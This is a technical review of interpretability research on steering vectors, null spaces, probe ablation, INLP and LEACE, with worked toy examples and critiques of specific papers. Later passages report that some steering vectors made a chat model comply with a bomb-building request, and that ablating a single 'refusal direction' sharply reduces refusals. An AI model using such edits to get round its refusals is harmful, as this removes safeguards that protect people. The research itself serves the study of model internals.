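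Venkatesh and Kurapath give a second argument, based on changing the coordinates of the activations. If $A$ is an invertible matrix, one can replace $h$ with $Ah$ and adjust the next layer's weights to cancel the change. The vector $Av$ then does in the new network what $v$ did in the old one. They acknowledge that nobody can exploit this in a model with fixed weights. The argument shows that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, but it doesn't provide a second steering vector for the same model.

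### Testing the argument on two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits in two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a vector $v$ as the difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a professional email and a casual text message. They then compared the text the model wrote under $v$ with the text it wrote under $v+v_\perp$, where $v_\perp$ is a random vector orthogonal to $v$. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, averaged 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only formality, politeness and humour, reported 0.080 and 0.100.

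These small differences are weak evidence of equivalence, partly because the two vectors are very similar. The random vector starts with a length of 1, and the procedure keeps the length of the sum close to that of $v$. Adding a vector at right angles to $v$ increases the length, so the lengths can stay close only if the addition is small. If $v$ is 10 units long, adding one unit at right angles gives a vector 10.05 units long whose cosine similarity with $v$ is 0.995. The two would probably behave alike even if the addition were not in a null space.

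$v$ itself probably had little effect on the scores, too. In the earlier version, random orthogonal vectors used without $v$ achieved 96–101% of its measured effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as evidence that the orthogonal vectors steer equally well. But random vectors have usually done very little in other experiments, so it seems more likely that neither kind of vector changed the scores much. The scores came from a rule-based count of formal or informal words and similar markers. For formality, differences of up to 0.022 amounted to less than 2.5% of the score, which implies that scores were around 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, even at a steering strength of zero. That leaves little room for any vector to make the text more formal.

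Venkatesh and Kurapath also predicted a high correlation between the scores under $v$ and under $v+v_\perp$. With ten random vectors per trait, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. These correlations don't support the claim that the two vectors are interchangeable prompt by prompt, although random sampling of the text would lower them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath added a vector $v_\perp$, equal in length to $v$, on top of $v$ and measured how far the logits moved. They divided this distance by the distance between the logits under $v$ and under a random vector. They interpret any ratio below 1 as support for their theory, and the ratios ranged from 0.49 to 0.90. Adding a vector that was truly in the null space would not move the logits, so the ratio would be 0.

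On the linear approximation, moreover, almost any orthogonal vector should give a ratio below 1. Suppose that $v$ moves the logits by a distance $s$ and that a random vector of the same length moves them by $r$ in an unrelated direction. The expected ratio is then

$$R=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+s^2}},$$

which is always less than 1. Solving for $r/s$ gives 0.56 at the lowest reported ratio and 2.1 at the highest. By this estimate, the orthogonal additions moved the logits between about half as far and twice as far as the steering vector did. The latest version of the paper also includes a direct comparison, in which an orthogonal addition of matched length moves the logits about as far as steering itself. Directions with that much effect are not in the null space.

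The latest version also estimates a null space from the activation covariance. This method finds directions along which activations vary little, but later layers may still respond strongly to a direction the model rarely uses. The equivalence also wasn't uniform across prompt types. For some types, $d$ reached about 0.7, close to the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect.

The paper's more interesting result is that vectors from different extraction methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32, whereas the five sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found were all similar. The toy Jacobian above shows that two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 could be equally effective. To show that the paper's vectors are, one would first have to show that each has a substantial effect of its own.

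A model's output under steering determines the steering vector only up to differences that the later layers do not respond to. This limit matters if a researcher also uses the vector for something other than steering. Two vectors $v$ and $v+v_0$ may have the same effect when added, but their dot products with an activation $h$, $h\cdot v$ and $h\cdot(v+v_0)$, can be very different. Monitoring or ablating $v$ may therefore give quite different results from monitoring or ablating $v+v_0$.

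### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) gives a more striking example, in which the vectors are exactly orthogonal and their effect is obvious in the generated text. G-W started with a vector of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python when added at layer 8. He then used gradient descent to search for another vector, orthogonal to the first, that produced nearly the same activations at layer 16. Each further vector had to be orthogonal to all the previous ones.

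The residual stream of this model has 2,048 dimensions, so the search could have found at most 2,048 vectors. It produced 1,558 before the vectors began to shrink towards zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python. Later ones more often made the model refuse, or comply with requests it would normally refuse. The published examples are all responses to one question about building a bomb, though Jacob G-W reports that the effect carried over to other kinds of prompt.

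Could all these vectors share a small component along one "true" code direction? Orthogonality puts a limit on this. If $n$ mutually orthogonal vectors have length $r$ and the same component $c$ along a unit vector $u$, then

$$n\left(\frac{c}{r}\right)^2\le 1.$$

The new vectors had to be about 20 units long to work. With $r=20$ and $n=800$, the shared component can be at most 0.71 units, a cosine of 0.035 with $u$. The vectors could therefore be almost entirely unrelated and still each have a small component along the same effective direction. They stopped working when Jacob G-W shortened them to 7 units, which would fit this explanation because the shared component would have shrunk too.

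The averages of these vectors fit the shared-component explanation less well. Averaging keeps a shared component at full size while the unrelated parts partly cancel, so the average should have been a good code vector. But the average of the first 20 led to an ordinary refusal, and the average of the first three made the model start explaining how to build a bomb. Averaging $n$ orthogonal vectors of equal length divides their length by $\sqrt n$, so the average of 20 vectors was only about 4.5 units long. When Jacob G-W lengthened the averages again, they produced code. Total length evidently matters as well as any shared component, so a single linear direction doesn't fully explain the results.

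These vectors show that the effective direction is not unique, at least for this behaviour in this model. The model may not have 800 separate mechanisms for writing code, though. The search trained every vector to reach the same state at layer 16, so they probably all rely on the same computation from there on. They are also nearly three times as long as the original vector, and nobody has shown that they occur in the model's activations when it writes code normally. Researchers have also found cones of effective directions for refusal.

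### One direction with several behaviours

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) constructs a counterexample to each of two assumptions that Chris Olah of Anthropic made explicit in 2024. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that if a direction represents a concept, adding more of it gives more of the concept. The second, "composition as addition", is that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors.

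In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train one vector $v_1$ and four strengths, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$. Adding $v_1$ scaled by each strength steered the model towards a different task, with little sign of the other three. One task was to write a response that another language model would judge negative in sentiment. The training rewarded the desired responses and penalised large departures from the model's usual predictions. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task, while their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

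Hewitt concludes that models process activation directions in a highly non-linear way. The experiments undermine the two assumptions about what a steering vector means, but neither pattern requires non-linear processing in the layers after the edit. Competition between outputs can produce both, even if every logit responds to steering in a perfectly linear way. Imagine that a model chooses between ordinary text, with a logit of 0, and four tasks, where task $k$ has the logit

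$$k\alpha-k^2.$$

Task 1 has the highest logit at $\alpha=2$, task 2 at $\alpha=4$, task 3 at $\alpha=6$ and task 4 at $\alpha=8$. Multiplying all the logits by five gives the leading task about 99% of the probability at each of these strengths. This is a more extreme version of the earlier case in which "ecstatic" overtook "happy" as the strength increased.

A similar example works for the sum of two vectors. In the table, each vector shifts each logit by a fixed amount, and the shifts add exactly.

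| Output | No edit | Add $v_1$ | Add $v_2$ | Add both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary text | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task 1 | −2 | **1** | −5 | −2 |
| Task 2 | −2 | −5 | **1** | −2 |
| Task 3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | **1** |

Each vector alone produces its own task, but together they produce task 3. This happens because each vector also raises the logit of task 3 by two, which is enough to make task 3 the most likely output only when both are present. If we checked only the most likely output, we would conclude that $v_1$ is specific to task 1 and miss its effect on task 3.

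These toy numbers don't show that Hewitt's models worked this way. Whole responses involve many tokens and many later computations, which may well be non-linear. Separating the two explanations would require measuring how the logits change with strength, because the finished text reflects both the changes and the competition. Under either explanation, success at one strength is evidence about the vector at that strength, but doesn't establish that the whole direction represents the behaviour.

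Hewitt rejects the objection that gradient descent can be made to find strange vectors, while a difference in means or a sparse autoencoder latent is more natural. Averages of activations in a high-dimensional space are also odd objects, and trained vectors usually steer better while damaging text quality less. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and Hewitt allows that such a definition may exist.

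The reply is a fair challenge, but controlling the model better doesn't make a vector more faithful to what the model normally does. Wang and Veitch's trained edits had already shown how widely control and faithfulness can diverge. Hewitt's experiments show that vectors with these properties exist, but not how often an ordinary difference in means behaves the same way. Hewitt accepts the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis and objects only to relying on linearity for a given feature without testing it.

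Defining a natural direction as one along which the model's own activations vary with the concept would rule out many arbitrary vectors. But intervening on a direction that meets this definition can still affect the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

### A route that is normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described such a case for the swap operation in 2023. For a swap to change the output, the two inputs must differ along the chosen direction, and later layers must respond when the component changes. A vector can meet both conditions by combining a part that varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but normally never varies.

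A network with one input, three hidden units and one output is enough to show this. The numbers follow the version in Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. For an input $x$, the hidden units and the output are

$$h=(x,0,x),\qquad \text{output}=2h_2+h_3.$$

The network copies its input $x$ to its output through the third unit. The first unit also holds $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second unit would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero, so it is dormant.

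The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ mixes the first two units and leaves out the third. Suppose the input is 1, and we replace the hidden activations' component along this direction with the component from an input of 5. The hidden activations for the two inputs differ by $(4,0,4)$, and the projection of this difference onto the direction is $(2,2,0)$. The swap therefore changes $(1,0,1)$ into $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. We would expect this output if the direction carried the input's value, but the third unit's activation is still 1.

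Directional ablation is just as misleading here:

| Edit, starting from $x=1$ | Along the third unit, $(0,0,1)$ | Along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | $(1,0,1)$, output 1 | $(1,0,1)$, output 1 |
| Swap in the component from $x=5$ | $(1,0,5)$, output 5 | $(3,2,1)$, output 5 |
| Directional ablation | $(1,0,0)$, output 0 | $(0.5,-0.5,1)$, output 0 |

Ablating the mixed direction sets the dormant unit to $-x/2$, which exactly cancels the signal from the third unit. The output is therefore zero for every input, even though the network still holds the information. A probe could also read $x$ perfectly from the mixed direction. Probing, swapping and ablation would all identify this direction, although it does not include the third unit, the only one that normally carries $x$ to the output.

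Makelov, Lange and Nanda then looked for the same thing in GPT-2. They used unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names as the giver of something. The model should complete the sentence with the other name, the recipient's. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. This method trains a direction so that swapping along it changes the output in the intended way.

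In the residual stream after layer 8, this method found a direction that changed the model's answer in most cases. It had a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with the difference in means, and its effect passed largely through the attention heads that earlier work had identified as copying the name. A second direction was then trained on the hidden units of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had not found to take part in the task. Swapping along this direction reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong names by about 1.3, whereas swapping all of the MLP's hidden units increased the gap by about 0.4. A search on an MLP with random weights produced a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect evidently did not require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

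The hidden layer of an MLP is a likely place for such directions. In GPT-2 small, this layer has 3,072 units and its output goes into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity have no effect on what the MLP writes, though activity along them can still vary with the input. The MLP can also write to most directions in the stream, including those that other components use to communicate. The residual stream itself has no null space of guaranteed size, so the example gives less reason for caution about residual-stream directions than about directions inside an MLP.

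### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda called these cases interpretability illusions. To detect them, they split a direction into a part in the null space of the MLP's output weights and a remainder that affects the MLP's output. They took it as a sign of an illusion if a swap along the whole direction worked much better than a swap along the remainder alone, because the null-space part must then be contributing to the effect.

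Wu and colleagues object that this criterion also rejects correct explanations. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit, $(0,0,1)$, is the correct direction. Relative to the output weights $(0,2,1)$, it splits into a null-space part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Swapping along the whole direction raises the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along only the remainder raises it to 1.8, an increase of 0.8, or 20% of the full effect, so the criterion classes the correct direction as an illusion. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ keeps 40% of its effect on the same calculation, so it scores better than the correct one.

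This result depends on the length of the remainder. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, whereas a true swap along a direction uses a vector of length 1. They expect rescaling to make the criterion even stricter, but in this example it loosens it. After rescaling, the swap takes the output to 5 for both directions, and the criterion rejects neither. Their wider point still holds, because neither version of the calculation distinguishes the correct direction from the misleading one.

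Nothing in a model's training or structure keeps its variables out of the null space of the weights that read them, so some of the variation produced by earlier layers will usually lie along directions that don't affect the next matrix's output. Wu and colleagues therefore agree that cases like the one in the MLP will be common, but they regard them as facts about distributed representations and consider the word "illusion" misleading.

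Wu and colleagues also question how much the GPT-2 experiment found. They prefer to measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives exactly the answer the hypothesis predicts. In their replication, it was 70% for the residual-stream direction and 4% for the MLP direction. They count 4% as a failure to find the variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had relied on the fractional fall in the logit gap, which can be large even when the model's answer stays the same. For instance, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit gap halves but that name is still the more likely answer.

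Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so many free parameters and so little data, gradient descent can find a direction that simply produces the second answer. Such a direction would probably not transfer to other facts, and its success is weak evidence of how the model recalls any of them.

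Requiring high interchange accuracy and testing on held-out examples would have excluded the weak cases in GPT-2, and any study that trains a direction should report both. These checks are not sufficient in general, because the misleading direction in the toy network produces the right answer for every pair of inputs, including held-out ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda are right that a perfect swap can act through a dormant route, though no swap in their GPT-2 experiment was close to perfect.

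A more useful check is to swap a larger part of the activation that contains the suspect direction. In the toy network, swapping the first two units together changes $(1,0,1)$ to $(5,0,1)$. The output stays at 1 because the dormant unit now receives its normal value of zero. Swapping the third unit together with either of the others still gives 5. The GPT-2 comparison between one direction and the whole MLP is the same kind of test and doesn't depend on the disputed criterion. Its result is consistent with the measurements of Wu and colleagues, who also found almost no name-position information in the MLP.

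## Experiments on small models with known variables

The three-unit network was easy to judge because its designers chose which unit carried the input. Nobody makes that choice in a trained model, but a researcher can train a small model on a task that requires tracking one particular variable. The researcher can then check whether an intervention removed that variable and whether the model still solves the task.

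### Tasks that fix the variable

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used three tasks of this kind. In parity, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and at every position the model outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the answers are odd, odd, even, odd. In permutation composition, each token swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the model outputs the combined rearrangement, one of six possibilities. In bracket depth, the model outputs how many brackets are still open. For ( [ ] ) the answers are 1, 2, 1, 0.

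In all three tasks, the answer is the variable. If an intervention makes the variable unavailable to the rest of the model, accuracy must fall to chance, which is one half for parity and one sixth for permutations. If accuracy stays above chance, either the intervention missed something or a later layer restored the variable. Film reviews don't allow such a strict test, because a model might classify them using cues that nobody has listed.

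The answer a model is trained to give also affects what it learns to represent. Jiang trained transformers on identical bracket sequences, some to report the depth and others to report the type of the most recently opened bracket. A probe for bracket type at the third of four layers was 96% accurate in the models trained to report type and 54% accurate in those trained to report depth, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference did not reappear in models with 1.4 billion parameters.

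### The variable survives the ablation

Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer model with a 128-dimensional residual stream: a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). Jiang trained each kind on three tasks, using four random starting points, or seeds, for each of the 15 combinations. For every model, Jiang fitted a logistic-regression probe at one layer, ablated the probe's direction there, and then fitted a new probe to the ablated activations.

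The new probe was about as accurate as the old one. For bracket depth in the transformer, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation. For parity in Mamba, accuracy rose from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 models, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy, and the other two were Mamba models trained on parity. A probe for a variable with $K$ values has up to $K-1$ independent directions, and the variable remained readable even after Jiang removed all of them.

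The ablation had therefore disabled one way of reading the variable without removing it. Even so, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy on bracket depth, while the models lost between 0 and 4.9% on parity and permutations. The variable was still present in both cases, so these results don't establish either of the usual conclusions, that the models need depth and that they don't need parity. Whether a model fails can depend on whether its later steps read the variable along the ablated direction or along another.

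Jiang also tested whether removing any direction with similar variance would do the same damage. Out of 10,000 random directions, he ablated each of the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe direction. Across 32 combinations of model and task, the relative drop from these controls was at most 0.004, so when ablating the probe direction did damage, the damage was specific to that direction. However, the appendix that describes the controls gives single-direction drops on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. Jiang doesn't explain why these are so much larger than the 0–4.9% reported elsewhere in the paper. The discrepancy doesn't affect the refitting result, but the headline figures may overstate the contrast between removing one direction and removing many.

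The choice of layer can also produce a spurious result. On bracket depth, every architecture had perfect probe accuracy at two to four consecutive layers, so which layer counted as best depended on how the software broke ties. For Mamba, it chose the third layer in two seeds, where ablation removed 12–14% of the accuracy above chance, and the fourth layer in the other two, where ablation removed none. If these figures had been averaged, the difference between layers would have looked like variation between models. Jiang instead used the earliest layer with probe accuracy within half a percentage point of the best.

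### Iterative nullspace projection

That one probe direction is not enough was already known in 2020. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, pointed out that a new classifier can often recover a variable after the removal of the first classifier's direction. Their remedy, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats the step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable.
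2. Remove the components of the activations that the classifier uses, which projects the activations onto its null space.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and continue until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

In one test on word embeddings, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%. A small non-linear network still reached 85%, because INLP removes only information that linear classifiers can use.

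To test what a model uses, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased a grammatical property from the final activations of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and measured how well it still predicted words. Removing coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) required erasing 264 directions and cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while erasing as many random directions left it at 89.7%. Information about where phrases begin was readable at that layer but not useful for predicting words. A probe identified phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the more common class, but erasing them did not reduce word-prediction accuracy.

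As a second control for amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word. Erasing the dependency labels had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which probably removed much other information too.

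### Removing a whole subspace

Jiang applied INLP to the small models, with a limit of 100 directions, and removed the resulting subspace while each model ran. On parity and permutations, nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of their accuracy above chance. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 0.039. Representations that had seemed unimportant under single-direction ablation seemed essential when the whole subspace was removed. The table shows some of the averages over four seeds.

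| Model and task | Directions removed | Probe accuracy left (chance) | Relative drop | Drop with random subspace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mamba-2, parity | 66 | 0.517 (0.500) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Mamba-2, permutations | 77 | 0.184 (0.167) | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Transformer, parity | 96 | 0.656 (0.500) | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| LSTM, parity | 100 | 0.859 (0.500) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Mamba, parity | 72 | 0.512 (0.500) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
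| Transformer, bracket depth | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

The Mamba-2 results are the most convincing, because a new probe did little better than chance and the models failed. The LSTM result on parity is harder to interpret, because parity was still readable with 86% accuracy after 100 directions were removed, yet the model lost nearly all its accuracy above chance. Jiang's own objection to single-direction ablation applies here, since a model can fail while the variable remains available. In seven of the ten parity and permutation combinations, INLP reached its limit before the probe fell to chance, so most of these results don't meet the strict definition of a necessity test.

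The random control is also less destructive than it looks, because removing 100 random dimensions out of 128 leaves, on average, 22% of the squared length of any given component. That may be enough for an output layer that only has to distinguish odd from even. The control therefore shows that losing 100 dimensions isn't harmful in itself, but it doesn't show that the model needed all 100 of the targeted directions. On bracket depth, removing even random subspaces of this size did serious damage, so Jiang compared removals of 32 directions instead. The transformer lost 0.83 of its accuracy above chance when the targeted directions were removed and 0.04 when random ones were removed.

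In one Mamba model trained on parity, INLP removed 23 directions and a new probe then scored 0.514, but the model still solved the task as well as before. The directions were removed at the last of the four layers, which is normally followed only by normalisation and a linear output layer. The output layer was therefore probably reading parity in a way that the new probe had missed, unless normalisation had recovered parity from the length of the activation. So the result doesn't establish that the model could do without linearly readable parity at that layer. Jiang gives this case little weight because results varied widely between seeds. For Mamba on parity, the drop in performance had a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.40.

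Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, fine-tuned on the tasks. Ablating a single direction at the layer with the best probe had reduced their performance on parity by 3.6% and 0.02%. Removing up to 256 directions eliminated 0.71 and 0.89 of their accuracy above chance, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. The erasure reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs across parity and bracket depth, and the standard deviation for Pythia on parity was 0.35. Jiang treats these drops as a lower bound on the damage from complete erasure. That would be right if removing more of the variable always did more damage, but the LSTM results show that the amount of damage doesn't always match the amount of erasure.

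In these models, ablation reduced accuracy on bracket depth most at a different layer from the one where the probe was most accurate. Mamba's probe was most accurate at the last of 24 layers, where it reached 99%, but ablating its direction there removed only 0.7% of the model's accuracy above chance. Ablation four layers earlier removed 46%. A researcher who chose the layer by probe accuracy would have concluded that the direction hardly mattered.

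### When one direction is enough

Jiang explains the refitting result with a two-dimensional example. Let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose the activation holds two copies of it, $h=(y,y)$. If the probe uses only the first coordinate, ablating its direction, $(1,0)$, gives

$$h'=(0,y).$$

The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate.

The outcome is different if we ablate the difference in means. The average activation is $(1,1)$ when $y=1$ and $(-1,-1)$ when $y=-1$, so the difference is $(2,2)$ and the unit direction is $\hat v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The component of $h$ along it is $\sqrt2\,y$, and

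$$h'=(y,y)-\sqrt2\,y\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,0).$$

One direction has removed both copies, and no probe of any kind can recover $y$.

Real activations contain other information, so they don't become zero, but part of the result holds in general. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved that if every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best predictor that always gives the same output. The converse also holds. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the one logistic regression minimises.

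The proof is short. For a linear predictor $b+Wh$ and a convex loss $L$, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average $\mu$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+Wh,\,y)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(b+W\mu,\,y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs $b+W\mu$ for every input, which is a constant.

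For a variable with two values, ablating the difference in means makes the two averages equal, so the theorem applies after removing one direction. For a variable with $K$ values, removing at most $K-1$ directions is enough. Jiang removed a complete probe, which also has $K-1$ directions, and the variable was still readable, so the choice of directions matters as well as their number.

A probe can give the wrong directions to ablate because its weights describe how to read a variable, while the difference in means describes how the activations change with it. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and another 0.1, and both are equally informative. Jiang's probes work on standardised coordinates, where the weights might be $(1,1)$. In the original units these become $(0.1,10)$, while the difference in means is proportional to $(10,0.1)$, so the cosine between the two is 0.02.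 Ablating the probe's direction would remove almost nothing from the first coordinate, which alone could still identify the class.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already compared the two approaches on gender in word embeddings. A single removal of the difference in means affected linear classifiers about as much as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. They note that the direction of INLP's classifier, a support vector machine, depends mainly on examples near the boundary between the classes.

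The number of INLP rounds needed to erase a variable depends on how the probes choose their directions, so it doesn't measure how many separately usable copies of the variable the model has. Jiang infers from the slow erasure in pretrained models that wider layers hold the variable more redundantly. But if $h$ contained 100 identical copies of $y$ and each probe used one coordinate, INLP would take 100 rounds, while ablating the difference in means would take one.

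INLP can also make a model seem to depend on a property more than it does. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments with three erasure methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which is the class's average minus the average of all the others. Word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% without erasure.

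| Property erased | INLP | As many random directions | Mean projection | As many random directions | LEACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% |

For two of the three properties, removing INLP's directions reduced accuracy less than removing random directions, so the large drops it caused are not evidence that BERT used those properties. Mean projection removed 41, 45 and 12 directions, compared with 779, 765 and 240 for INLP, and reduced accuracy more than its random control every time. All three methods brought probe accuracy close to or below the rate for guessing the most common class. BERT seems to use dependency labels, but it loses 7 to 15 percentage points without them rather than 85.

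LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues derived from their theorem, makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. They used it to erase part of speech at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure had no measurable effect. A similar method, which zeroes the components in the same kind of subspace and ignores correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods satisfy the theorem, so part of the damage can come from how the erasure is done, even when linear erasure is complete. Marshall and colleagues had objected to zeroing a component for a related reason.

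### How far this qualifies Jiang's title

The experiments in Jiang's *Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test* support the claim in its title well for directions taken from a probe. That claim is too broad for the difference in means of a two-valued variable, because removing that one direction eliminates the advantage of every linear predictor, as measured by loss. Jiang ablated probe directions, the leading directions of the probe's weight matrix, principal components and INLP subspaces, but not the difference in means or the LEACE subspace.

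Parity would be a good variable to try this on. In most of the small models, parity became readable only at the last layer, where little more than the linear output layer remains. If the class averages were equal there, the theorem suggests that the output layer could do hardly better than guess, so ablating one direction might do as much damage as INLP did by ablating 66 to 100. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because normalisation comes before the output layer and could make the averages unequal again.

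Equal averages are also not a full test of necessity, for three reasons. First, the theorem is about loss, and accuracy can stay above chance even when the averages are equal. Suppose one class has nine activations at 1 and one at −9, and the other has nine at −1 and one at 9. Both averages are zero, so no linear predictor has a lower loss than a constant, but the sign of the activation still identifies the class 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one class above the other and can also stay above chance.

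Non-linear traces can remain too. If one class always has activations of $\pm2$ and the other $\pm1$, with positive and negative values equally common, both classes have the same average but can be distinguished by absolute value. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed the difference in means, a non-linear classifier still identified gender with 81.6% accuracy. The later layers of a transformer are non-linear, so they could in principle use such traces. In Jiang's models, non-linear probes were hardly better than linear ones before any ablation, but Jiang doesn't report how they performed after it.

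The guarantee also applies only to the layer, token positions and data for which the averages are equal. At other layers the classes may differ along another direction, so ablating the same vector everywhere doesn't extend the guarantee. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted a new eraser at each layer in turn, using activations already altered by the earlier erasers. Refitting the probe, as Jiang advises, is also useful for the difference in means, since it takes little work and shows whether the class is still readable at a given layer.

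### Bracket depth in the residual stream and in attention

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to continue bracket sequences. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open and match its type, whereas in Jiang's task the answer is the depth itself. The main measure, accuracy on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart, was over 98%.

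A linear probe on the last layer's output predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67. Ablating the depth direction from the residual stream caused no drop in accuracy on four harder versions of the task. The experiments also probed for distance, the number of steps between two tokens in the tree of nested brackets. Removing the eight main distance dimensions lowered accuracy by only 0.015, while removing eight random dimensions lowered it by 0.485. Blocking attention had a much larger effect on accuracy. In the second layer, each closing bracket directed about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that one link lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

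Sharma and colleagues conclude from another experiment that attention probably does use the readable geometry, although the results above seem to show that the model ignores it and relies on attention instead. An attention head computes its attention weights by comparing queries with keys, which are both linear functions of the residual stream, $q=W_Qh$ and $k=W_Kh$. They passed the probe-aligned directions through $W_Q$ and $W_K$, removed the resulting components from the queries and keys, and recomputed the attention. Removing 8, 16 and 32 dimensions reduced the share of attention on the matching bracket by 0.778, 0.816 and 0.890.

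Timing may explain the difference. The probes were fitted to the output of the final block. If the residual-stream ablation was also applied there, it came after attention had found the matching bracket, while removing the components from queries and keys acts before that step. The comparison has other weaknesses. One experiment measured accuracy and the other measured attention. The study also reports no random control for the queries and keys, which matters because removing eight random dimensions from the stream of this 64-dimensional model was so damaging. It doesn't report refitting the depth probe after ablation either, so depth may have remained readable.

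The evidence that the model depends on the attention link is much stronger, though the link's location varied between models. One model trained from a different seed reached similar accuracy using attention in its first layer instead of its second. In a version of the experiment with simple English sentences, blocking one second-layer link from the subject to the verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. The fourth also used first-layer attention and failed only when both links were blocked.

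## Refusal as the most studied case

Researchers have tested the single-direction claim more thoroughly on refusal than on any other behaviour of chat models. Companies train these models to decline harmful requests, but the models also decline for other reasons, such as when a request is unclear or beyond their abilities. Nobody can define the variable behind refusal as exactly as parity or bracket depth, so it is harder to tell whether an edit has removed it. But several teams have studied refusal with different methods in many models, and their results can be compared.

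### The original claim

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they computed many difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and kept the one that affected refusal most while changing other behaviour least. Ablating its direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding the vector made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

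In "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction", Arditi et al. selected the vector for its effect but tested it on separate prompts, so the effect is real. Because they selected it this way, a typical difference-in-means vector may work less well. They call the paper an "existence proof" and acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

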